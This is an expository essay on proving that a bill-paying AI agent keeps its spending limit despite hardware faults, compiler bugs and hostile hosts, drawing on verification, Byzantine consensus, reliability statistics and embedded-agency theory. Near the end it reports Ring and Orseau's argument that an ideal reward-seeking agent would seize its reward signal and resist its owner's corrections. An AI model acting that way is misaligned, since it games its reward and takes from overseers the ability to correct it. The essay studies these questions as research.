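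In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) verified correctness and secrecy together for a processor with branch prediction and interrupts. The email server's problem also arises in hardware, because an instruction set lets the processor choose when to respond to an interrupt. A malicious design could respond at once if a secret bit is 1 and later if it is 0. Their specification therefore requires the choice to be some fixed function of public information, but leaves open which function, and how many cycles an instruction takes. They added branch prediction in less than a day without changing the specification, and verified a second processor with a quite different structure without changing it meaningfully.

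The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address held in a special register, so a program that writes a secret there reveals it at the next interrupt. The contract had treated such writes as harmless, and so had Conoly and colleagues' description of the same instruction set. Lau and colleagues couldn't finish the proof until they corrected the contract.

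Combining the proof with an automatic check of a compiled encryption program, Salsa20, gave a theorem about the circuit itself, so nobody has to trust the contract or the compiler. The theorem covers one core, a small instruction set and timing measured in whole clock cycles. It does not cover power consumption or physical attacks, and the proof takes the behaviour of the memory system as given.

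Verification of commercial processors is far behind. Their designs are secret, and Reineke suspects that they are too complex for even their makers to verify with current methods. Arm and Intel promise that certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle, but these promises don't cover speculative execution, and how to state them precisely as contracts is still an open question. For now, researchers test commercial chips against contracts instead, and have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

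Complexity may become less of an obstacle. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) reports the first proof of its kind for a buildable processor with several cores that reorder their instructions, and AI agents did most of the proof work. The proof shows the processor computes the right results but doesn't address what information it leaks.

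### Several hosts, some of which lie

An owner who trusts no single host can run a copy of the bill-paying agent on each of n machines. Suppose up to f of these machines may have Byzantine faults, meaning that they can behave arbitrarily, including by sending false messages and coordinating with one another. The class C then contains every arrangement in which at most f of the n machines are faulty.

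The owner has accounts at several banks, so no bank sees the whole day's spending. Each bank pays a bill if q of the machines have signed it. The machines keep a shared, numbered list of the day's payments. An honest machine signs at most one bill as payment number k. Before signing, it checks that payments 1 to k − 1 each have q signatures and that the new total is at most 100 euros. If no two bills can both get q signatures for the same number, there is only one list, and the agent stays within its limit.

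The numbering is necessary. Without it, three bills of 40 euros could each collect three signatures out of four, with the liar signing all three bills and each honest machine signing two. Each honest machine would have a total of 80 euros, but the day's spending would be 120.

Two conditions determine how many machines the owner needs:

1. The f liars may refuse to sign anything. The honest machines must be able to manage alone, so q ≤ n − f.
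2. Two groups of q machines have at least 2q − n members in common. At least one of these must be honest, because an honest machine won't sign two bills with the same number. So 2q − n ≥ f + 1.

Putting the largest allowed q, which is n − f, into the second condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or

n ≥ 3f + 1.

With four machines, one of them dishonest, q is 3. Any two groups of three share at least two machines, and at least one of those is honest, so two bills can't both become payment number 1.

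With three machines, q can be at most 2, because otherwise the liar could block every payment by staying silent. Call the honest machines A and B. The liar sends A an electricity bill for 70 euros and B a rent bill for 70 euros, both as payment number 1, and signs both. A and B each sign the bill they received, so each bill has two signatures. If the network is slow, A and B won't find out about each other's bill in time, and the banks pay 140 euros.

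The rule so far protects the limit but doesn't guarantee progress. Four machines can get stuck if two honest ones sign the electricity bill, the third honest one signs the rent, and the liar signs nothing. Practical protocols such as PBFT add rounds of messages to recover from this.

Under the usual assumption that messages may be delayed for an unknown length of time, no protocol can guarantee agreement unless fewer than a third of the machines are faulty. *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* (2021) gives this bound as f < n/3, where f is the number of faulty machines and n is the total. The bound goes back to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), by Pease, Shostak and Lamport. According to Lamport, people had generally assumed until then that three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty one.

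Under stronger assumptions, 2f + 1 machines are enough. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017), for example, assumes signed messages and a known limit on message delays. Before signing, A and B can forward to each other what the liar sent them and wait until the limit has passed. Each then holds two conflicting messages signed by the liar, which proves the lie. The delay limit is a risky assumption if a hostile host can slow down the network.

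Assuming that faulty machines only crash is also enough. With three machines and q = 2, any two groups share a machine, and a machine that only crashes won't sign two bills with the same number.

*Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016) explains that a trusted counter inside each machine has a similar effect. The counter gives each message a different number, so the liar can't present two bills as payment number 1. This moves part of the trust from the hosts to the maker of the counter.

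### When several machines count as one

The theorem assumes only that at most f machines misbehave, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) correctly says. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) incorrectly describes it as assuming that machines fail independently. Independence matters when justifying the bound, because a shared owner or a shared fault can cause many more than f machines to misbehave.

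Moving from four machines to seven lets the owner tolerate false answers from two machines instead of one. But the move makes the system less safe if the four machines belonged to four different companies and one company runs three of the seven. If that company is dishonest or suffers a break-in, three machines can give false answers, which is more than the system tolerates. The design of *RCanopus* (2018) avoids this by hosting each machine in a group with a different cloud provider and counting a breach of one provider as one fault.

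Different owners may still run the same software on the same kind of processor. If a compiler bug removes the agent's check on the total, all four machines will sign a bill that takes the day's spending to 160 euros. The theorem then counts all four machines as faulty, even though no host has lied. The usual remedy, which *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) recommends, is diversity, such as different operating systems or separately written versions of the program.

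Using different programs or models to check one another helps less than one might hope. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program sometimes failed together. The same can happen when several language models vote on whether an action is safe, since models from one family may share a weakness and make the same mistake. Even unrelated models can all approve a forged bill if they rely on the same forged evidence.

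## Proofs that hold with a stated probability

A proof over a class of platforms has to cover every platform in the class, however rare. When faults are accidental, the owner may be able to estimate how rare the bad platforms are. The owner can then attach a probability to the theorem's premise without changing the theorem.

### The chance that the premise fails

Suppose the owner has a proof of M ⇒ S for the bill-paying agent. On any day M either holds or fails, so

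Pr(S fails) = Pr(S fails and M holds) + Pr(S fails and M fails).

The proof makes the first term 0, and the second can't be larger than the chance that M fails. So

Pr(S fails) ≤ Pr(M fails).

If M fails on one day in a million, the agent overspends on at most one day in a million. The chance that it overspends at least once in a year is then at most 365 in a million, or about 1 in 2,700. This bound holds even if faults on different days share a cause, because overlap between them only lowers the true figure. The owner can add doubts about the proof in the same way. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the proof checker accepted a false proof, the owner adds 1 in 10,000 to the bound.

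The bound is often loose, because many faults do no harm. If the agent has spent 90 euros and a disturbance flips one of the seven binary digits of its total at random, only four of the seven possible flips lower the total and so make overspending possible, and one of those lowers it by just 2 euros. But tightening the bound this way requires working out what each fault would do, which the simple bound avoids.

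Estimating Pr(M fails) is the hard part. Some of M concerns events that can recur, such as a memory cell changing its value. The rest consists of claims that are permanently true or false, such as that the chip's design implements the ADD instruction as the manual describes. It is less obvious what a probability means for these claims.

### Software that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, separate chance from ignorance. Because of chance, nobody can predict the next toss of a coin, even someone who knows that the coin is fair. Someone who doesn't know whether it is fair is also ignorant, and can reduce that ignorance by tossing the coin many times.

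Littlewood and Rushby's problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was entirely correct, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs, and "possibly perfect" if there is some chance that it is perfect.

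The same arrangement would also work for the bill-paying agent. The bank could run a small limiter, separate from the agent, that blocks any payment that would take the day's spending above 100 euros. In this example, a "demand" is a bill that the agent should refuse.

1. The agent's owner overspends only if the agent wrongly orders the payment and the limiter lets it through.
2. A perfect limiter never lets it through. To be on the safe side, assume that an imperfect one always does.
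3. Overspending then requires that the agent fails on this demand and that the limiter is imperfect.
4. Whether the limiter is imperfect doesn't depend on which bill has arrived. Once the two probabilities are known, the events are therefore independent, and the owner can multiply them.

If the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the limiter has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance of overspending on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

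Multiplying two agents' failure rates would be a mistake, because one agent's failure is evidence that the bill was a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. If two complicated agents each fail on one demand in 1,000, and all the failures come from the 1 per cent of bills that arrive close to midnight, then each agent fails on a tenth of those bills. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, which is one in 10,000. Multiplying the failure rates would give one in a million. Step 4 avoids this mistake because imperfection doesn't vary from bill to bill.

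The two probabilities can still be connected through the owner's ignorance. If the agent fails in testing, the owner may wonder whether its designers and the limiter's both misread the rules. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a number c for everything that could defeat both systems at once:

Pr(system fails) ≤ c + Pr(agent fails) × Pr(limiter is imperfect).

British assessors often won't accept a claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for c. In the example, that value doubles the bound to 2 in 100,000. Cutting the limiter's chance of being imperfect to 1 in 1,000 would then lower the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000.

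A correctness proof makes it more likely that software is perfect, but not certain, because the specification may be wrong. *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (Rushby, 2013) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines near the end of a 2005 flight from Hong Kong to London. The healthier of its two fuel-control computers was supposed to control the connection to the rest of the aircraft, but the system chose one that could not use the connection at all. The backups stayed off because the two computers had not both failed. The crew found some tanks critically low on fuel and landed in Amsterdam. Rushby uses the incident as an example of software that was correct but imperfect, and attributes every aircraft incident caused by software to flawed requirements.

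Testing can't supply very small numbers. Aviation rules require a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per hour, and demonstrating that by testing would take 114,000 years. Rushby therefore splits the figure in two:

Pr(software fails) = Pr(it is imperfect) × Pr(it fails, if imperfect).

The record of flight software supports a failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour. One explanation is that careful development leaves a chance of imperfection that small. Another is that development reduces that chance only to 10⁻⁴, and testing ensures that imperfect software fails at a rate of only 10⁻³. Rushby says he does not know which is right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the method for AI agents, because the first explanation implies that development makes imperfection a thousand times less likely than the second does.

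Confidence in a system before deployment and experience with it afterwards reinforce each other. An overview from SRI International, the research institute where Rushby works, reports a result by Strigini, Povyakalo and Bishop. If an owner is 90 per cent sure that a system has no faults, and it then handles m demands without failing, the owner can be reasonably confident that it will handle the next 10 × m as well. Without the earlier confidence, the same record would barely justify confidence about another m.

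A short calculation shows why. Let x be the chance that a faulty agent would get through m demands. If the demands are independent, the chance of a failure in the next 10 × m is

0.1 × x × (1 − x¹⁰) / (0.9 + 0.1 × x).

This never exceeds about 7 per cent, whatever x is, because a very faulty agent would probably have failed already and a slightly faulty one will probably last a good while longer. For an owner who was only 50 per cent sure at the start, the maximum is about 40 per cent. Both figures assume that future bills resemble past ones.

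### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

An owner who finds Pr(M fails) too high can try to lower it by adding redundant parts. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956) shows how far redundancy can reduce the probability of failure.

He assumed that each component gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else. Then, if a memory keeps a bit by copying it repeatedly, the chance that the bit is right gradually falls toward one half, because each cycle multiplies its distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. If ε is one in a million, the chance that the bit is still right after a million cycles is about 57 per cent.

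His first remedy is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01 this is 0.000298, about 34 times better than a single copy.

That figure assumes a perfect vote-counter. If the counter gives the wrong output with probability 0.01, the total error probability becomes 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.000298, or about 0.0103, which is slightly worse than having no copies. No machine can be more reliable than the single component that produces its final answer. Tripling every step of a long calculation is also impractical, because the number of components triples with each step and reaches about 2 × 10⁷⁶ after 160 steps.

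Von Neumann's better method replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires, which means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of them are on and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, further components combine wires from different parts of the bundle to correct stray ones, so no single component decides the answer. When ε is 0.5 per cent, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires goes wrong about 3 per cent of the time, and one on bundles of 10,000 wires goes wrong less than once in a billion times. If ε is above about 1 per cent, no number of wires is enough. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time.

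All of this depends on independence. Suppose that, with probability 0.001, a dip in the power supply corrupts all three copies of the agent's total at once. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0013,

more than four times the earlier figure. Making each copy ten times as reliable would now lower the total only to 0.0010. A processor core that always gets a certain sum wrong is a shared cause of the same kind if all three copies run on it.

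### Adding up the faults in a program

Redundancy makes the machine more reliable, but the owner still needs to know how its remaining faults affect a particular program. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely, a programming language for working this out. Rely was designed with chips in mind that save energy by allowing occasional errors, which are acceptable in tasks such as video compression.

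Rely takes a list of how reliable each operation is. In their example list, unreliable arithmetic, comparisons and memory reads each work with probability r = 1 − 10⁻⁷, and writes always work. The analysis starts at a program's result and goes backwards, multiplying by r for each unreliable operation that the result depends on. The agent's spending check might look like this:

new := total + bill
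ok := (new ≤ 100)
return ok

Suppose total and bill are in unreliable memory and the other two variables are in reliable memory. Let R(x) be the probability that x has the value it would have on perfect hardware.

1. The result is right with probability R(ok).
2. The comparison that produces ok may fail, so R(ok) is at least r × R(new).
3. Computing new takes two reads and an addition, so R(new) is at least r³ × R(total, bill), where R(total, bill) is the chance that both were right to begin with.
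4. The check is therefore right with probability at least r⁴ × R(total, bill), or about 0.9999996 × R(total, bill).

The analysis is cautious, because it ignores the possibility that an operation fails and the answer comes out right anyway.

The running total carries errors from one bill to the next. If the agent checks 100 bills a day and stores each accepted total, the bound for the whole day is r⁴⁰⁰, so the chance that any check goes wrong is at most about 4 in 100,000. This assumes that the bills arrive intact and the midnight reset works. If nothing limits the number of bills, Rely assigns the total a reliability of zero, because that reliability could keep falling. The agent therefore needs a daily cap on the number of bills for Rely to give a useful guarantee about its spending.

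Carbin and colleagues applied the analysis to part of a video encoder that compares one block of pixels with 20 others. This code performs 2,564 unreliable operations for each comparison. Rely derived a reliability of 0.994885, which meets the programmer's requirement of 0.99.

Shared causes of failure weaken these proofs less than they weaken redundancy, which relies on one part working when another has failed. If each of 400 operations fails with probability at most 10⁻⁷, the probability that at least one fails is at most 400 × 10⁻⁷, however the failures are related. But this bound depends on 10⁻⁷ being right for the machine in question, and a few processors in every 10,000 have defects that make them fail far more often on certain calculations.

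Rely also assumes that the processor fetches and decodes instructions correctly and jumps to the right places, and that the checks that keep a program inside its own arrays always work. The chance that any of these assumptions fails has to be added to the bound.

### Surviving any single fault

Perry, Mackey and colleagues (2007) use no fault rates in their proof in *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language*. They assume that at most one fault occurs while a program runs, and that it can change any one of the processor's registers to any value at any moment.

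Their programs do everything twice, in a "green" calculation and a "blue" one. To send a payment order, the bill-paying agent would proceed as follows:

1. The green calculation works out the order and puts it in a queue inside the processor.
2. The blue calculation works out the order again, using different registers.
3. A special instruction compares the two, and sends the order only if they match. Otherwise the machine signals a fault.

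The special instruction is necessary because ordinary software would leave a gap between comparing the two orders and sending one with a normal instruction, and a fault could occur in that gap.

Duplicating every computation is easy to get wrong, and a compiler can undo it. Many compilers detect when a program computes the same value twice and keep only one calculation. Both colours would then use the same register, and one fault could corrupt both orders identically. Perry and colleagues therefore designed rules that a checker applies to the compiled code. Green values may depend only on green values, and blue only on blue. Every write or jump requires matching orders from both colours, and without faults the two must always compute the same values. Merging the two calculations breaks these rules, so the checker rejects the resulting code.

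If a program passes the check, any run with one fault provably sends exactly the same outputs as a run without faults, or sends the first part of them and then stops. The machine also provably never reports a fault when there hasn't been one. The first result is enough for the owner's spending limit, because if a full day's payments stay under 100 euros, so does the first part of them. It doesn't guarantee that the agent pays every bill, since a fault may stop it.

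In simulations, the protected programs took 34 per cent longer to run, much less than the doubling one might expect. The theorem assumes that error-correcting codes protect the memory and the program's instructions, and that the hardware for comparing orders works. Perry's thesis, *Reasoning about Software in the Presence of Transient Faults*, develops the approach into three related systems of rules.

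To turn the theorem into a probability, the owner needs the chance of two or more faults in one run. Suppose the agent starts a fresh run each day, and independent faults occur in its registers once every 1,000 days on average. The chance of at least one fault in a day is about 0.001, and the chance of at least two is about 0.001²/2, or one in two million. The proof therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about 2,000. Most of that reduction disappears if faults tend to occur in bursts.

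### Fault rates known only as intervals

Rely needs an exact lower limit for the reliability of each operation, and the last calculation needed an exact average, but real fault rates vary with temperature, age and the data a chip is handling. Von Neumann called his fixed ε unrealistic and described a better assumption, though he did not pursue it. Under that assumption, faults may depend on one another and on the state of the machine, but in any given state a component fails with probability at most ε.

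Robust Markov decision processes are a way of calculating with assumptions of this sort. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The robust version gives only a set of allowed probabilities, often an interval for each outcome. Whoever does the calculation then assumes that the true probabilities are the worst ones allowed. If V(s) is the chance of eventually overspending from state s, then

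V(s) = min over actions, max over allowed probabilities p, of Σ p(s′) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Suppose the agent can run its next spending check on either an old processor that engineers have tested thoroughly or a new one that they know less well. The fault rates in this example are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic readable.

| Outcome | Old processor | New processor | Chance of overspending afterwards |
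|---|---|---|---|
| The check wrongly accepts a bill | 0.002 to 0.003 | 0 to 0.006 | 1 |
| The check gives the right answer | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The processor crashes and the agent stops for the day | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0 |

The worst case gives as much probability as possible to the most harmful outcome, then to the next most harmful. For the old processor, that means 0.003 for a wrong acceptance, the minimum of 0.010 for a crash, and the remaining 0.987 for a right answer. The chance of overspending is

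0.003 × 1 + 0.987 × 0.01 + 0.010 × 0 ≈ 0.0129.

For the new processor it is 0.006 + 0.984 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0158, so the agent should use the old one.

Using single best estimates could lead to the opposite choice. If engineers estimate the chance of a wrong acceptance at 0.0025 for the old processor and 0.001 for the new, and the chance of a crash at 0.015 for both, the totals are 0.0123 and 0.0108. The new processor is probably better, even though the old one gives the stronger guarantee.

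Programs called probabilistic model checkers repeat this step backwards from the last bill of the day to the first. The resulting bound allows every rate to take its worst value at every step. It therefore holds even if the rates drift during the day, provided they stay within their intervals, but it can be very pessimistic.

The proof also assumes that the intervals contain the true rates. If the owner is 99 per cent sure that they do, the remaining 1 per cent is added to the bound, which rises from 0.0129 to about 0.023. Most of the increase comes from ignorance of the rates rather than from chance, and better hardware would do little to reduce it. Wider intervals would make the owner surer but raise the worst case.

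### Faults that someone chooses

These calculations treat the time and place of a fault as unrelated to the harm it would do, but a hostile host chooses both. Pr(M fails) then becomes the chance that the host decides to attack, which hardware testing cannot reveal and which probably rises with the amount of money in the account. A good record does not help either, because a host can run the agent without interfering for 1,000 bills and then change the total when a large one arrives. The calculation that used m good demands to justify confidence about the next 10 × m therefore no longer applies.

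How much of the guarantee remains depends on what the attacker can choose. An attacker who can only send bills will look for one that makes the agent fail, so the owner has to replace the agent's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 1. The chance that the limiter is imperfect is still 1 in 100, because a perfect limiter has no bill on which it fails. The bound therefore rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, before adding c. If the attacker can also tamper with the limiter while it runs, the bound of 1 in 100 no longer holds.

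The theorem of Perry and colleagues covers every possible single fault, including the one an attacker would most like to cause. But a host that can change one register can make the same change to both the green and the blue order, just as it could alter both copies of the total, so the estimate of one in two million derived from the theorem no longer applies.

Robust models include an opponent that always chooses the worst probabilities the intervals allow. If the host can make the check accept a bill at will, the interval for a wrong acceptance is 0 to 1, so in the worst case the agent is certain to overspend, whichever processor it uses.

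Rushby recommends weaker assumptions for security as well as for reliability, because "the bad guys attack your assumptions". A probability is meaningful against an attacker only if it comes from a random choice that the attacker can neither see nor influence, such as the choice of a secret key. An agent has trouble making such a choice on a machine whose owner can read its memory.

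## Agents that reason about their own hardware and software

In the proofs so far, engineers study the platform before the agent runs on it. An agent could also collect evidence about its own machine while it runs, and act on what it finds. This is difficult because the agent has to reason about the machine using that same machine.

### Proving that an agent acts correctly on its beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify agents whose programs keep an explicit list of beliefs and choose actions by rules that refer to the list. A belief in this sense is an entry in a database, and it may be false. Where an ordinary safety proof would establish the first of these formulas, theirs establishes the second:

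□ ¬bad (at every moment, nothing bad is happening)

□ B ¬bad (at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening)

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, gave the robot's program all combinations of "I see a person" and "I don't". It confirmed that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. This result is about the robot's decisions and holds whatever the sensors report. To conclude that the robot actually finds the survivor, Dennis and colleagues had to add three premises: the sensors detect a person exactly when one is there, the robot is always in the square it believes it is in, and the survivor stays still. They consider it an advantage to state these premises explicitly,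 because an ordinary model of the world could contain them in places where no user would look.

The same method would prove that the bill-paying agent never orders a payment when it believes that the payment would take the day's total above 100 euros. To prove the spending limit S, the owner must also assume that the total stored in the agent's memory is never lower than what it has spent. A flipped bit can make this assumption false without affecting the theorem about the agent's decisions.

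The verification also rests on a less obvious premise about the platform, because the model checker ran the robot's program on a simulated computer that applied its rules correctly. A robot whose processor evaluates 160 ≤ 100 as true will pay the bill even if every belief in its database is right. The platform assumption M therefore has two parts here, that the agent's beliefs are accurate and that the machine correctly applies the agent's rules to them. Verification relative to beliefs doesn't need the first part, but it needs the second as much as any other proof does.

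Adding beliefs about the platform doesn't change this. Suppose the agent has a rule to make no payments while it believes its memory is faulty. A proof that it follows the rule gives little protection unless something ensures that the agent believes this when its memory is faulty.

### Checking assumptions at run time

One way to connect beliefs to facts is to monitor the assumptions of a proof while the system runs. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, describes how to find assumptions suited to this. Let Φ* be the property people want, such as that a car never hits anything. Φ* may depend on objects that the car can't detect, so the designer replaces it with a property Φ of the car's own state, sensor readings and outputs. Σ is a description of which sequences of readings the sensors can produce. The designer then looks for an assumption Ψ, also about things the system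 can observe, such that

1. in every environment consistent with Σ, a system that satisfies Φ also satisfies Φ*;
2. in every such environment, the system satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ;
3. the system can check Ψ cheaply as it runs;
4. Ψ fails well before Φ does, so that there is time to react.

In Seshia's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 metres a second past a line of slower cars, any of which might pull out. It needs 40 metres to stop. It can avoid a collision if the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 metre a second and the next at less than 0.5. The remaining three are beyond its braking distance, so their speed doesn't matter yet. The self-driving car measures the two speeds every few milliseconds. If either is too high, it switches to a more cautious mode with a weaker guarantee.

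Seshia worked out these conditions by hand, but an algorithm can find them in small cases. It treats the system and its environment as opponents in a game and computes every way the environment can force a failure. It then selects a set of moves to forbid that has a low total penalty, with each move at least a chosen number of steps before the failure. For a car that had to keep another car in view, the algorithm produced three forbidden moves, with one step of warning. Seshia acknowledges that the method scales poorly and uses a very simple model of the sensors.

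Monitoring also makes it less risky to prove something under a simplifying assumption. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, used a single description of the environment to generate both the model for the proof and the run-time monitor for a cruise-control agent. With every combination of inputs allowed, the model checker explored 4,906 states in about half an hour. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe cut this to 1,677 states and about eight minutes. They then altered the agent so that it always obeyed the driver. It still passed verification under the assumptions, but in a simulator a driver who accelerated at the wrong moment could cause a crash. The monitor reported the broken assumption as the driver accelerated. This is much better than a false sense of safety, but it does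 not meet Seshia's fourth condition.

A monitor can also substitute for a proof that is infeasible to produce. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers a system that uses a neural network to interpret its sensors. Because it is infeasible to prove that the network always behaves as the rest of the system needs, the method derives the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that ensures safety, and checks the outputs against it at run time.

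For the bill-paying agent, Ψ could be that the two stored copies of the total agree. This check takes one comparison and happens before the money is sent, so it meets the third and fourth conditions. A hostile host violates the first condition because it can give the agent any readings, regardless of what is really happening. Σ then contains every sequence of readings, so no property of the readings implies anything about the real payments. Seshia's method also assumes that the system is known and only its environment is uncertain, but doubt about the processor extends to the monitor.

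### Agents inside the world they model

Some theorists have tried to describe an agent that treats its own hardware as one more uncertain part of the world. Most start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally rational agent. In outline, AIXI chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, a).

The sum runs over every program q that would have produced the agent's observations so far. Each q is a hypothesis about the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. R(q, a) is the total reward the agent would receive in environment q if it took action a now and kept choosing actions by the same rule.

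No computer can run AIXI, because the sum has infinitely many terms and nobody can tell in general which programs belong in it. More important here, AIXI observes the world from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but whose brain is not in the game. Each program q is a hypothesis about what the agent will observe next, and none can express the possibility that a disturbance will alter the agent itself. AIXI therefore has the platform assumption built in, and no evidence could convince it that its memory is failing.

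A real agent, which Demski and Garrabrant call embedded, differs from AIXI in four ways. It has no fixed boundary through which all its inputs and outputs pass. It is smaller than its environment. It can reason about and improve itself. It is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring formalized some of this in 2011 and 2012. In the model from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the agent outputs an action and a proposal for its own next program at each step. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run next, which may differ from the proposal. The agent can also tamper with its own inputs. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, an ideal reward-seeking agent would set its reward signal to the maximum and from then on behave as if its only aim were to keep its program unchanged. Such an agent would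 resist unwanted changes to its program, but it would also resist its owner's corrections.

In that model the environment can rewrite the program, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the device, so that the environment also does the agent's computing. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program. Let π₂, π₃ and so on be the later states of the agent and of whatever else in the world matters to the designer. The value of a history up to step t − 1 is

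V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states πₜ. Here ρ is the probability of each next state, u scores the history from 0 to 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1. The best agent is the initial program, within some limit on its length, that has the highest V.

The formula has no term for the agent's actions because the world computes everything the agent does. The only choice left is which π₁ the programmer picks. For the bill-paying agent, let u be 1 on days when spending stays within the limit and 0 otherwise. V is then the expected share of days, suitably weighted, on which S holds. Flipped bits, compiler bugs and dishonest hosts are all included in ρ, and M is no longer needed as a separate premise.

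This definition is hard to improve on as a statement of what the owner wants, but somebody has to supply ρ, and the definition gives no method for finding the best program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau and Ring also point out that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent does well in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that recognises its code, always gives it a reward of 0, and gives every other agent a reward of 1. Thompson's poisoned compiler, which recognises one program and sabotages it, is a practical example.

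The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied how an embedded agent could learn about its world. Nate Soares set out the problem in a 2015 report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. The agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains the agent and computes it. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, AIXI's success depends on the true world being among its hypotheses, but an embedded agent is too small to hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis. It can't hold an exact model of its own computer either, because a record of every bit of memory would fill the memory and leave no room for the agent. Any agent that reasons about its platform therefore has to use a simplified description, and needs some reason to think the simplification is harmless.

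Later work has made progress on a narrower problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI cannot consider a world containing another AIXI, because it only considers computable hypotheses and AIXI is not computable. MIRI researchers found a way around this with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. An agent like AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach, partly because an ordinary program can approximate such an oracle more and more closely. The approach is still seriously limited because it describes an agent with unlimited computing power.

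Wyeth and Hutter analyse a more direct change, in which AIXI predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. They prove that this agent can fail to learn even a world that repeats the agent's last action. The failure requires a sequence of actions chosen by an adversary, and they don't know whether the agent would ever produce one itself. With a standard correction to its probabilities, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic world.

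### What a passed self-test is worth

A more practical agent could simply test its machine. Suppose that 1 per cent of machines are faulty, that the test catches 90 per cent of faulty machines, and that sound machines always pass. Of 100,000 machines, 99,000 are sound and pass. Of the 1,000 faulty ones, 100 pass. The chance that a machine is faulty after passing is therefore

100 / 99,100 ≈ 0.1 per cent,

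a tenth of what it was before.

Now suppose that the 1,000 bad machines belong to hosts who forge every pass. All 100,000 machines pass, and the chance that a given one is bad is still 1,000 in 100,000, or 1 per cent. In general, if p is the chance beforehand that the machine is bad and f is the chance that a bad machine passes, then

Pr(bad, given a pass) = p × f / (p × f + 1 − p).

When f is 1, this equals p, so the agent has learned nothing.

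Most owners will worry about both accidental faults and hostile hosts. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 bad machines have accidental faults and 100 have hostile hosts. If 90 of the faulty machines and all 100 of the hostile ones pass the test, the chance that a machine that passes is bad is 190 in 99,190, or about 0.19 per cent. Hostile hosts account for a tenth of the risk before the test and more than half afterwards. Further tests can remove more of the accidental faults, but they can't reduce the chance of a bad machine below about 0.1 per cent.

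The calculation is easy to misuse even for accidental faults. Repeating the same test may add nothing, since the processor core at Facebook that miscalculated 1.1 to the power 53 would pass any number of tests that used only the power 52. Also, f has to include every way an agent on a bad machine can record a pass, including when the test runs correctly and detects the fault but the processor then takes the wrong branch.

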